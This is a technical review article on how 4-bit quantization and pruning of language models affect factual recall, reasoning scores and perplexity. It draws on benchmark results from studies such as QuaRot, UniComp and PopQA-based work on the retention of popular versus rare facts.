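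(7 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 3.8

(7 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 3.0

(7 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 3.6

(7 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 3.6

The largest number is now 3.8, so the step is 0.54, and the sums round to 7, 6, 7 and 7 steps. Applying the same four sums to the rounded numbers undoes the rotation and gives 7.33, 0.27, −0.27 and 0.27. The small numbers are inexact but nonzero, with the right signs. The outlier now has an error of 0.33, but the total squared error has fallen from 0.36 to 0.15.

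The effect is much stronger in a real layer. Each sum contains the outlier divided by the square root of the list's length, so with 4,096 numbers each sum contains only a 64th of the outlier.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used this rotation to quantize weights, activations and the model's stored context to 4 bits. They built most of the rotations and their inverses into the weights, where the two cancel and leave the full-precision model's output unchanged. A few rotations have to be computed while the model runs. The largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion weights, kept 99% of its average score on six standard tasks, and its perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.79. None of these tasks requires the model to write out a fact from memory. Four test common sense or the ability to continue a passage, and two consist of multiple-choice science questions.

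Sathyanarayanan and Xu found crest factors of 3.5–3.9 after a full rotation, close to what random numbers from a bell curve would give. About a fifth of the activations entering the last feed-forward matrix still fell in the deadzone, but they carried only 0.5% of the energy.

### Perplexity and recall in four models

The four models were Llama-3.2-3B, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and Xu asked each model 1,000 closed-book questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Each prompt included five sample questions with answers, and an answer had to match the key exactly. In the main comparison, the weights stayed at full precision, so any loss came from quantizing the activations. For each model, the researchers chose the clipping ratio that gave the lowest perplexity.

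Quantization raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 7%, from 7.81 to 8.36. The full-precision model answered 562 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly, and the quantized model answered 503, a drop of 10.5%. On NQ-Open, correct answers fell from 215 to 182, a drop of 15%.

The table gives the relative changes for all four models. Qwen3-4B appears twice because the standard rotation doesn't fit one of its layers. CoQA is a reading test in which a short passage contains the answer.

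| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +7.0% | −10.5% | −15.3% | −2.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +6.2% | −14.0% | −11.1% | −0.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +15.7% | −16.6% | −21.5% | −3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, full-width rotation | +9.7% | −13.1% | −22.8% | −1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, rotation in blocks | +30.3% | −26.2% | −37.1% | −6.0% |

The small losses on CoQA resemble the 2023 results, in which pruned models could still use a text after their recall of trivia had begun to decline. Losses were larger on other reading tests. On LongBench, which uses much longer documents, scores fell by 8–15% with the best rotation for each model. (Gemma-2-2B can't take inputs that long.) On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic on numbers in a passage, Qwen3-4B lost 17% with the full-width rotation, more than it lost on TriviaQA.

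After adjusting for guessing, four-bit activations reduced exam performance almost as much as factual recall. Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score fell from 56.5% to 53.6%, so its margin over the 25% expected from guessing shrank by 9%, compared with a 10.5% loss on TriviaQA. The corresponding losses were 12% and 14% for Gemma-2-2B, and 14% and 17% for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Comparing a percentage of perplexity with a percentage of accuracy

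Sathyanarayanan and Xu summarize these results as a 6–16% rise in perplexity and a 10–23% fall in closed-book accuracy. The perplexity range excludes Qwen3-4B with blockwise rotation, where perplexity rose by 30%.

Perplexity rose by 6–16% in the models in the table, which is too much to call stable. In the pruning experiments by Jin, Clement and colleagues, it had risen by only 1–3% at the highest sparsity where trivia accuracy was still within tolerance. A developer who accepted at most a 5% rise would have rejected every model in the table. The table is therefore weak evidence that models forget facts while perplexity barely changes, and better evidence of how much factual knowledge they can lose when perplexity rises modestly but visibly.

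Comparing the two percentages is also less informative than it looks, because the result depends on the units, and a given percentage change in one measure need not correspond to the same percentage change in the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average loss from which perplexity is calculated rose from 2.06 to 2.12 nats, or 3.3%, while the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA rose from 43.8% to 49.7%, or 13.5%. In these units, the damage to recall looks four times as large as the damage to prediction. But comparing the 7% rise in perplexity with the fall of 5.9 percentage points in accuracy makes perplexity seem to overstate the damage.

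Perplexity doesn't always change by a smaller percentage than accuracy. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu lowered Qwen3-1.7B's clipping ratio to 0.5, perplexity rose by 51% and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 33%. Perplexity has no upper limit, while accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so as damage increases, the percentage rise in perplexity must eventually exceed the percentage fall in accuracy.

In the table, Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 7.81 to 8.36, an increase many developers would accept for faster arithmetic, but the model also lost about one in ten of its correct trivia answers. Developers could not have inferred that loss from the perplexity figures alone. Quantizing the weights as well as the activations, using GPTQ, raised perplexity only a little further, to 8.74, but more than doubled the drop on TriviaQA, from 59 answers to 133.

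### Which answers the models lost

These drops are net figures. Across the 2,000 questions, each model at its best 4-bit setting got 139 to 164 wrong that it had answered correctly at full precision, and got 44 to 58 right that it had previously missed.

The imbalance is doubtful evidence that quantization removes knowledge. Sathyanarayanan and Xu take it as a sign of such a loss because they would expect gains and losses to be closer in number if quantization only made answers noisier. But a trivia question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so random noise can easily move a model off a right answer and will seldom move it onto one. Losses would then outnumber gains even if the noise had erased nothing.

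Quantization was more likely to remove answers that only one model could give than answers that all the models could give. For each question a model had answered correctly, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three full-precision models could also answer it. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, quantization removed 43–51% of the answers that no other model could give and only 6–9% of those that all the others could give. The contrast was weaker in Qwen3-1.7B, at 43% and 19%. Only 18 of that model's correct answers were unique to it, so the 43% is based on about eight lost answers.

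Different quantizers also tended to remove the same answers. The sets of answers lost under two settings of one model overlapped 1.1 to 2.6 times as much as chance would predict, so some facts seem to be easily lost however the activations are rounded.

A fact that only one model gets right might simply be one in which that model had low confidence. To check this, Sathyanarayanan and Xu computed each full-precision model's confidence in the correct answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They then used logistic regression to estimate how two main factors, the model's confidence and the number of other models that answered correctly, changed the odds that quantization removed a correct answer. The regression also accounted for differences between the four models and between the two sets of questions.

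Each additional model that knew the answer multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. If a model has a 50% chance of losing a fact that no other model knows, it has about a 9% chance of losing one that all three others know. The model's own confidence added little once the regression accounted for the other models. Its coefficient was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

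A simpler comparison gave the same result. Sathyanarayanan and Xu sorted the answers into four groups by how confident the models were in them. Within every group, quantization removed 38–56% of the answers that no other model knew and 9–12% of those that all the others knew.

They suggest that the number of models that get a fact right reflects how robustly a model has stored it, rather than the model's confidence in it. Their measure of confidence doesn't fully establish this, because it includes the probability of the correct answer but not that of the most probable wrong one. Even a fairly probable correct answer may be easy to overturn if a wrong one is almost as probable. The number of models is also a coarse measure, particularly because two of the four belong to the same family and were probably trained on similar texts. It also differs from a fact's popularity, and Wu and colleagues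 found that popular facts suffered more than rare ones.

### Random noise with the same perplexity

Comparing two damaged models with almost the same perplexity avoids the problem of units. Sathyanarayanan and Xu produced such a pair from Llama-3.2-3B. In the first model, they quantized the rotated activations to 4 bits with a clipping ratio of 1. In the second, they replaced the rounding errors with Gaussian noise of the same power, which lacked any structure the rounding errors might have had.

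The full-precision model answered 777 of the 2,000 questions correctly. Rounding removed 227 of these correct answers (29%), and the noise removed 506 (65%). Perplexity was 8.84 with rounding and 8.94 with noise, so someone comparing the two versions by perplexity would have thought them nearly equivalent, even though the noise removed more than twice as many correct answers.

In a third version, each rounding error kept its size but got a random sign. This version lost 242 answers, about as many as with ordinary rounding, so the signs made little difference. The way the error sizes were distributed across the activations protected the model's knowledge, and the bell-curve noise didn't copy that distribution.

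This is the clearest evidence in the study that perplexity can hide a loss of knowledge, but it comes from an artificial kind of damage and mainly from one model. In Qwen3-1.7B, rounding removed 211 answers and noise removed 247, a much smaller difference. The experiment shows that models with equal perplexity can differ greatly in recall, but not that the quantizers people use often produce such differences.

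Among real quantizers, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found one comparable case. Unrotated models break down at 4 bits, so the researchers also tested them at 6 bits. At 6 bits, unrotated Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 14.98 and answered 230 fewer TriviaQA questions than the original. A rotated 4-bit version with a low clipping ratio had a slightly lower perplexity of 14.19 but answered only 117 fewer. Both perplexities were more than 50% above the original's 9.39, so the damage to both models was already clear from perplexity. In the other three models, rotated and unrotated versions with similar perplexity had lost similar amounts of knowledge.

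Sathyanarayanan and Xu think the deadzone explains such cases, because it deletes part of the signal in a coordinated way, unlike random noise. Their direct evidence comes from a test of reading instead of recall, in which the prompt listed 16 pairs of random tokens and the model had to give the partner of one of them. They applied only the deadzone part of the error to unrotated 6-bit models. This caused about half as much damage as the complete error in Llama-3.2-3B, and slightly more damage than the complete error in Qwen3-1.7B. (The parts of an error can partly cancel each other, so their effects don't add up to 100%.) After a full rotation, the deadzone accounted for at most 38% of the damage in any model.

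### A full-width rotation for Qwen3-4B

The last matrix in each of Qwen3-4B's feed-forward layers takes a list of 9,728 activations. QuaRot's software can build Hadamard rotations only for certain lengths, and 9,728 isn't one of them. The obvious workaround is to cut the list into 19 blocks of 512 and rotate each block separately. An outlier then spreads over only the 512 numbers in its own block. Each of those numbers receives about 1/23 of the outlier, compared with about 1/99 if the entire list were rotated together.

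On ordinary text, this model's crest factor averaged 6.1 with block rotations and 3.9 with a full-width rotation, and the energy in the deadzone fell from 2.6% to 0.6%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu built the full-width rotation by combining two smaller Hadamard matrices, of sizes 76 and 128. The mathematics is old, and one widely used software library already stored the matrices needed, but nobody had shown how much the choice of rotation affects recall.

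A Hadamard rotation starts with randomly chosen signs, so the comparison was repeated with three sets of signs. The average loss on TriviaQA fell from 112 to 60 correct answers per 1,000 questions, and the improvement was clear in all three runs. On NQ-Open the loss fell from 72 to 56 per 1,000, which was clear only when the three runs were pooled. The full-width rotation took about as long as the rotation in blocks for batches of 256 tokens or more. For a single token it took about 50% longer in unoptimized code, which matters for a chatbot that writes one token at a time.

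Ten of the 42 popular open models they surveyed have at least one layer with this problem, but few are likely to benefit as much as Qwen3-4B, which had the most extreme outliers of the seven affected models they measured. In Qwen2.5-7B, the next most extreme, the full-width rotation reduced the TriviaQA loss from 0.038 to 0.018. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, where rotation in blocks had already removed most of the outliers, the full-width rotation made no difference that they could detect.

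A developer using perplexity would have chosen the better rotation here. Qwen3-4B's perplexity was 10.29 with the block rotation and 8.67 with the full-width rotation, compared with 7.90 for the original model. The test on pairs of random tokens, which is supposed to measure an ability more directly, showed no clear difference between the rotations when both used a clipping ratio of 1.

### Perplexity as a ranking tool

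Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared 34 pairs of settings, each pair from the same model. In 33 of the pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. The random-token test gave the right order in only 27. Some of the settings were deliberately poor, such as one that rounded up or down at random, which made the order easier to get right. The pairs also overlap, because they come from only 18 settings. For perplexity, the 95% interval for the share of correctly ordered pairs is 85% to 100%.

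This agrees with an earlier conclusion that seems more favourable to perplexity. Jin, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* that perplexity "can serve as a proxy metric for quantized LLMs on most benchmarks". They quantized the weights of three Qwen chatbots, with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights, and tested them on ten benchmarks. Among the 3-bit and 4-bit versions, the correlation between perplexity and benchmark scores averaged 0.79 in strength, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was strongest for a Chinese exam (0.93) and school mathematics (0.91), and weakest for one measure of summary quality (0.22).

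These correlations mix the three sizes of model, so they may overstate how well perplexity tracks compression damage. The largest model predicts text better than the smallest and also scores higher on exams, so perplexity and scores would be correlated even if quantization had done no harm. Comparing versions of the same size is a fairer check. Jin, Du and colleagues report average perplexity and average accuracy on five benchmarks for four versions of each model, which gives 18 same-size pairs. In 16 of them, the version with the lower perplexity also had the higher accuracy.

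Both studies therefore support using perplexity to choose between quantized versions of one model, but neither shows that a developer can use it to estimate the size of the damage. Jin, Du and colleagues point out that their 4-bit models scored about as well as the originals despite a noticeable rise in perplexity. They suspect that benchmark scores are too coarse to register small changes. They didn't quantize activations to 4 bits, and they tested knowledge with multiple-choice exams, so their results don't conflict with a loss of 10% or more in free recall.

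Comparisons between models show that perplexity can rank knowledge losses almost correctly while measuring their size poorly. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, reduced the weights of small models to about 2.6 bits each and asked the models to define 429 rare English words. Perplexity rose by 44.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 47.6% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small IBM model, but the number of correct definitions fell by 3.6% in the first and by 43.6% in the second. Larger rises in perplexity still tended to go with larger losses across all nine quantized builds for which Singh and colleagues measured it, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

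The absolute level of perplexity can also mislead. A 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity of 15.4 and defined 47% of the words, while the uncompressed Qwen2.5-0.5B had a perplexity of 15.3 and defined 68%. Both models use the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable. After compression, the larger model predicted ordinary text only about as well as a model a sixth of its size, and it knew fewer rare words.

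Even within one model, perplexity ranks versions less reliably when they were compressed in different ways. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Perplexity ranked the six versions correctly for classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is good or bad news, but not for questions that required calculations with figures from company reports. The GPTQ version had better perplexity than the AWQ version but gave fewer correct answers on all of the numerical tests. These questions came with the relevant text, so they tested reasoning rather than stored facts.

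Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results contain a similar case for recall. Llama-3.2-3B had a perplexity of 8.74 with 4-bit weights and well-tuned 4-bit activations, and 8.84 with full-precision weights and untuned activations. The second version's higher perplexity suggests slightly more damage, yet it had a net loss of 166 correct answers over the 2,000 questions, compared with 199 for the first. Chance could account for some of this small difference, but it is a reason for caution in comparing perplexities when only one version has quantized weights.

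Mild compression may also change perplexity too little for a meaningful ranking. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that perplexity followed no consistent trend as the number of bits per weight decreased, and that several intermediate formats stayed close to the 8-bit version. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026), rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits slightly lowered perplexity, which would rank the compressed model above the original, even though 18.7% of the active features that Duan tracked had degraded. These features are activation patterns that a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, had learned to detect. They are not facts, and a model may give the same answers after some of them have changed.

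## Studies in which facts survive compression better than reasoning

Several recent studies seem to contradict the trivia results. They tested compressed models on a wider range of tasks and found that knowledge survived well, while multi-step reasoning declined much more.

### Knowledge and reasoning scores in UniComp

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly using the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They pruned half the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT, quantized the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ, and quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits with SmoothQuant. They also tested distilled models, which developers make by pruning a model and then training the rest to imitate the original. One of these, Nvidia's Minitron-Depth, keeps half Llama's layers.

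Their knowledge score averages retention over five tests: MMLU, PIQA, the easy and hard sets of ARC (school science questions), and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage). The reasoning score averages retention over GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The models write out their reasoning before answering in these three tests.

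| Method | Llama, knowledge | Llama, reasoning | Qwen, knowledge | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 83.7% | 40.2% | 90.4% | 79.2% |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 85.5% | 47.5% | 93.4% | 76.5% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 99.9% | 81.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 99.8% | 87.4% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 97.2% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
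| Minitron-Depth | 92.3% | 47.0% | | |

Pruning reduced reasoning more than knowledge in both models, and two smaller models with 3 billion weights showed the same pattern. The effect of quantization depended on the model. GPTQ left Llama's knowledge score intact but lowered its reasoning score by almost a fifth, mostly because its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. In Qwen, GPTQ preserved both scores equally well.

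Minitron-Depth is weaker evidence that facts survive the removal of weights, because Nvidia trained the model on about 94 billion tokens after pruning it. The model may have relearned some of what it had lost.

One reason to expect a larger loss in reasoning is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step of an eight-step problem right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer, it solves 0.98⁸, or 85%, of the problems. If compression lowers the success rate per step to 94%, it solves only 61%. Accuracy on single-step questions would fall only from 98% to 94%.

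Some of the reasoning scores are suspiciously low, however. When von Rad and colleagues pruned one region of Llama at a time, removing 9.6% of all its weights, the model kept only 10% to 21% of its reasoning performance. It kept 40% when Wanda removed half of its weights. Qwen3-32B scored 0.8% on GSM8K after pruning with SparseGPT and 72.6% after pruning with Wanda, although the SparseGPT version had the lower perplexity. Faulty runs, or answers that the scoring program couldn't read, seem more likely explanations than a loss of arithmetic ability.

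The results also depend on the sample used for compression. Von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with problems from MATH, GSM8K and ARC, and pruned Llama again with SparseGPT. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 48.3% to 56.9% on MMLU. The new sample resembled the tests, so it may have preserved the ability to handle exam questions as well as the ability to reason. With AWQ, the new sample made little difference to Qwen's reasoning but lowered Qwen's HellaSwag score from 79.6% to 54.7%.

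### Correcting for guessing

All five of UniComp's knowledge tests are multiple choice. PIQA has two options per question and the others normally have four, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 50% on PIQA and 25% on the rest. Dividing the compressed model's raw score by the original model's counts these correct guesses as retained knowledge.

The usual correction assumes that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others at random. If the chance of a lucky guess is c, then:

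score = k + (1 − k) × c

k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a model's score on four-option questions falls from 65% to 58%. Its retention is 58/65, or 89%. But according to the formula, the share of answers it knows has fallen from 53.3% to 44%, a retention of only 82.5%. Subtracting 25 from both scores and dividing 33 by 40 gives the same figure.

The correction is approximate, because a model that can rule out two options guesses better than chance. Still, it makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. The table shows corrected scores for Llama-3.1-8B after pruning with Wanda.

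| Test | Full precision | Pruned | Retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| ARC, hard set | 53.5% | 45.0% | 84% | 70% |
| ARC, easy set | 77.7% | 68.2% | 88% | 82% |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| PIQA | 80.7% | 76.0% | 94% | 85% |
| Average | | | 84% | 72% |

On MMLU, the closest to a test of learned facts, the pruned model lost more than half of its margin over guessing. HellaSwag and PIQA, which mostly test common sense, raised the average.

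The gap between knowledge and reasoning remains after this correction. GPQA-Diamond is also multiple choice, and the pruned model's score of 23.3% was slightly below what guessing would give. If that score counts as zero, average reasoning retention falls from 40% to 17%, which widens the gap. The gap is narrower when MMLU is compared with only the two mathematics tests: the model kept 43% of its MMLU margin over guessing and about 25% of its accuracy on each mathematics test. In Qwen, Wanda preserved about 90% of the MMLU margin, 87% of the GSM8K score and 56% of the MATH-500 score, so only the harder mathematics declined much more than exam knowledge.

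### Choosing an answer and writing one

Even after this correction, answering a multiple-choice test is a different task from answering a trivia question. In UniComp's knowledge tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. In the two mathematics tests, the model has to write a long solution and end with the right number. The knowledge and mathematics tests therefore differ in answer format as well as in the ability they measure. Jaiswal and colleagues had already found that pruned models held up better on MMLU than on written trivia answers.

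In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of format by asking the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. They used Wanda to prune half of the weights in Qwen3-8B and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages. The model lost 21% of its accuracy on average when it had to write the answer, but only 5% of its margin over guessing when it chose among four options.

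These prompts included a passage containing the answer, so the experiment tested reading rather than recall. The size of the difference also varied between models, and in the smaller Qwen3 models multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written-answer accuracy. The results can't be used to convert UniComp's knowledge scores into trivia scores, but they show that a model can still do well on multiple choice when it no longer writes many of the correct answers.

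Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, recalculated 13 published rankings of which abilities damage affects most, either correcting for guessing or comparing only tests with the same format. In nine of them, the differences between abilities shrank, disappeared or reversed. In results that Li and colleagues published in 2024 for 3-bit models, school mathematics had appeared more fragile than MMLU performance. After correction, the losses were still larger in mathematics, at 42% against 38% on MMLU for a model with 7 billion weights, and 34% against 17% for one with 13 billion.

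Wang and Bagci's own experiments used eight models and asked short questions in four formats. Extra steps again made a task more fragile. Sums failed earlier with each additional number, in all 20 combinations of model and type of damage that they could compare. Naming the capitals of well-known countries was among the most robust tasks in every model, but MMLU questions on history, geography and similar subjects were more fragile than average. Whether facts outlast reasoning therefore depends partly on which facts a researcher tests.

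### Scaling laws for recall and reasoning

*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against the trivia results. Its recall tests include TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which require models to write their answers, while four of its five reasoning tests are multiple choice. If format alone explained why knowledge survived better in UniComp, recall should have looked more fragile than reasoning here, but it did not.

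They quantized five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using GPTQ. At 3 and 4 bits, they varied the size of the compression sample and the number of weights that share a rounding step. They then fitted a formula to the scores in each of three categories, which they call memorization, application and reasoning:

−ln(S) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

S is the score after the correction for guessing, N the number of weights, B the number of bits, C the number of passages in the compression sample, G the number of weights in a group and A a constant. The left side is zero for a perfect score and grows as the score falls. The further an exponent is from zero, the more the left side changes when that quantity changes. The researchers repeated the exercise with three Llama-3 models.

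| Models and category | Size, α | Bits, β | Sample, γ | Group, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, memorization | −0.315 | −0.964 | −0.040 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3, application | −0.409 | −0.982 | −0.023 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | −0.405 | −1.356 | −0.034 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3, memorization | −0.249 | −1.596 | −0.060 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3, application | −0.447 | −1.462 | −0.045 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3, reasoning | −0.373 | −1.645 | −0.071 | 0.080 |

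In Qwen3, the exponent for bits is about 40% larger for reasoning than for memorization, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. In Llama-3, it is only 3% larger, well within the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues present the Llama-3 results as confirmation, but they match the Qwen3 results only in which exponent is larger.

The share of its score that a model loses depends on the starting score as well as the exponent, so a 40% larger exponent for reasoning doesn't mean a 40% larger loss. Moving from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the left side of the formula by 1.25 for recall and by 1.37 for reasoning. If both scores start at 50%, recall falls to 42% and reasoning to 39%. But the two scores rarely start equal. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, with 128 sample passages and groups of 128 weights, the fitted formulas give a fall from 34% to 26% for recall and from 48% to 37% for reasoning, a relative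 loss of about 24% in each. Reasoning is more sensitive to the number of bits, but recall starts lower, and in this formula the same multiplier removes a larger share of a lower score.

Zhou and colleagues tested only one 8-bit setting per model, so their formulas mainly describe the step from 4 bits to 3 and are unreliable for estimating the loss between 16 bits and 4. Two of the five recall tests also accept an answer if it is among the model's five most probable ones, which makes recall look more robust to compression than an exact match would.

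Zhou and colleagues attribute the fragility of reasoning to errors that build up over long chains of deduction. That may apply to GSM8K, where the model writes out its steps. In their four multiple-choice tests, the software only compares the probabilities of the options, so errors can't build up over written steps. Zhou and colleagues also class the hard set of ARC questions as reasoning, while von Rad and colleagues class it as knowledge in UniComp, so a lower score on that set would support opposite conclusions.

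They describe memorization as particularly dependent on the compression sample, but the intervals for the three categories overlap, and in Llama-3 the estimated effect is largest for reasoning. The effect on memorization is small at 3 and 4 bits. For the 4-bit Qwen3-8B above, increasing the sample from 8 to 1,024 passages raises the predicted recall score from about 33% to 35%.

At 2 bits, the sample matters much more, and there is stronger evidence that recall survives compression better than reasoning. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights failed at everything. In models with at least 4 billion, a large enough sample and small groups of weights restored much of the recall score, but reasoning failed at every setting.

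### Exam subjects in eight languages

In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) compared subjects within a single exam, so the answer format was the same throughout. The exam was a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro with ten options per question, in eight languages including English and Yoruba. Soualhi quantized four small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families to 4 bits with NF4, which needs no calibration data.

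Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points in chemistry and physics and by 5.6 in mathematics, but by only about 3.7 in law and psychology. Soualhi concludes that accuracy falls more on multi-step problems than on questions that depend on associations a model has learned. Engineering lost the least of these subjects, at 3.3 points, which doesn't easily fit that conclusion. Soualhi suggests that engineering questions mostly test factual recall, but didn't check this by sorting the questions by type.

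These falls are in percentage points, so their relative size also depends on the starting scores. Suppose a model scored 45% in chemistry and 25% in law before quantization. With ten options, guessing gives 10%, so a fall of 7.5 points in chemistry would remove 21% of the margin over guessing, and a fall of 3.7 points in law would remove 25%. Soualhi doesn't report starting scores by subject, so we can't tell which subject lost the larger share of its margin.

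The averages also include models that could barely complete the exam. At full precision, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi, well below chance, because it often failed to produce a valid option. Soualhi also switched off the models' thinking mode, so they couldn't write out intermediate steps. The results are weak evidence of how these models would reason in normal use.

### Reasoning, recall and perplexity

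Compression can harm reasoning more than recall and still harm recall more than perplexity suggests. Evidence for either claim doesn't count against the other, because the first compares two abilities and the second compares an ability with a measure of text prediction.

In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, Qwen3-4B at its best 4-bit setting lost more accuracy on DROP, which often requires arithmetic, than on TriviaQA. It still lost about one in eight of its correct trivia answers, while perplexity rose by less than 10%.

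UniComp's pruning results don't test whether perplexity hides a loss of facts, because pruning with Wanda raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity by 53%, from 5.61 to 8.61, and a developer would have known that the model was damaged. GPTQ is more relevant because it raised perplexity by only 2.5%. Llama's multiple-choice knowledge score hardly changed under GPTQ, which is good evidence against a large loss of the knowledge those tests measure. But the model never had to produce a fact unaided, so the tests could have missed a moderate loss in free recall.

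## Whether rare facts are lost before popular ones

An average recall score doesn't show which facts a model has lost. Rare facts seem likely to go first, because a famous author's birthplace may appear thousands of times in the training data and a minor author's only once or twice. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Uncompressed models had stored the two kinds at rates only about 5 points apart, but they already recalled the rare facts much less reliably.

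The evidence from compressed models is mixed. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that models with 4-bit activations lost answers that no other model could give far more often than answers that all the others could give. Wu and colleagues sorted facts by popularity and found almost the opposite. Their compressed models kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones.

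### Retention by popularity

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B under eleven methods that quantize or prune weights. Their main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 closed-book questions built from templates that ask for facts such as a person's occupation or a film's director. PopQA records how many views the Wikipedia page of each question's subject received, and the researchers used these counts to split the questions into three equal groups: head, middle and tail.

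They calculated retention separately for each group, r_g, and subtracted the retention over all questions, r:

relative retention shift = (r_g − r) × 100

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each group has 1,000 questions, and the original model answers 450 correctly in the head, 170 in the middle and 160 in the tail. The compressed model answers 315, 119 and 144. Retention is 70% in the head and middle, 90% in the tail and 74.1% overall, so the shift is −4.1 points for the head and +15.9 for the tail. The head is still the most accurate group, at 31.5% against 14.4% for the tail. The head's shift is small because the head supplies most of the original model's correct answers, which keeps overall retention close to the head's.

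The real results were similar. Head facts remained the most accurate group in nearly every model that still worked, but they usually lost the largest share of their original accuracy. The table shows the changes on PopQA for the three models, with each compressed model's perplexity as a multiple of the original's.

| Compression | Perplexity | Tail shift | Head shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ or OmniQuant | 1.03–1.19 times | within 5.3 points of zero | within 5.3 points of zero |
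| Unstructured pruning, 50% sparsity | 1.3–25 times | +16.5 to +28.4 | −1.3 to −13.8 |
| N:M pruning, 2:4 and 4:8 | 1.5–6.1 times | +22.7 to +39.5 | −3.6 to −14.4 |

Retention was higher for the tail than for the head in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, but the size of the difference varied. Popularity made little difference with the three standard 4-bit methods. The large shifts occurred in pruned models whose perplexity had risen by at least a third, so they provide little evidence about losses that perplexity would fail to reveal.

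Removing whole layers could also produce wide gaps between tail and head retention. With ShortGPT, which removes the layers that change their input least, the gap peaked when 10–15% of the layers were removed, at 42 points in Llama, 45 in Qwen and 53 in Gemma. It narrowed at 25%, where Llama had almost no correct answers left in any group.

### Lost answers and new answers

Retention is a net figure, so Wu and colleagues also report a loss rate. Their printed formula divides the number of lost answers in a group by the number of questions in it, but the reported rates make sense only as shares of the answers that were correct before compression, which is also how the paper's appendix describes them. Llama answered 26% of the PopQA questions correctly before compression, so it could lose at most 26% of them, but the reported loss rate is 35% with 5% of the layers removed and 99.4% with magnitude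 pruning at 70% sparsity.

With 5% of its layers removed, Llama lost 19.1% of its correct answers in the tail and 38–40% in the middle and head. Even 4-bit GPTQ removed 22.3% of Llama's correct answers overall.

Another 4-bit version of Llama shows that such losses can occur with little sign in perplexity. It was made with AQLM, a method that encodes small groups of weights together, and its perplexity was 8.45, the same as the GPTQ version's to two decimal places. But it lost 56.5% of the correct answers, two and a half times as many as the GPTQ version, and its tail shift of +22 points was far outside the range of the other 4-bit methods. However, the perplexities were measured on at most 8,192 tokens of text, and something may have gone wrong in these AQLM versions of Llama, since the 3-bit version lost more answers (73.1%) than the 2-bit version (59.2%).

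The results on popularity are much less consistent on Head-to-Tail, a second set of about 18,000 questions drawn from databases of films, books, academic papers and general knowledge. The tail again had higher retention than the head in most cases (82 of 105), but the head had the higher loss rate in only 48, compared with 93 on PopQA.

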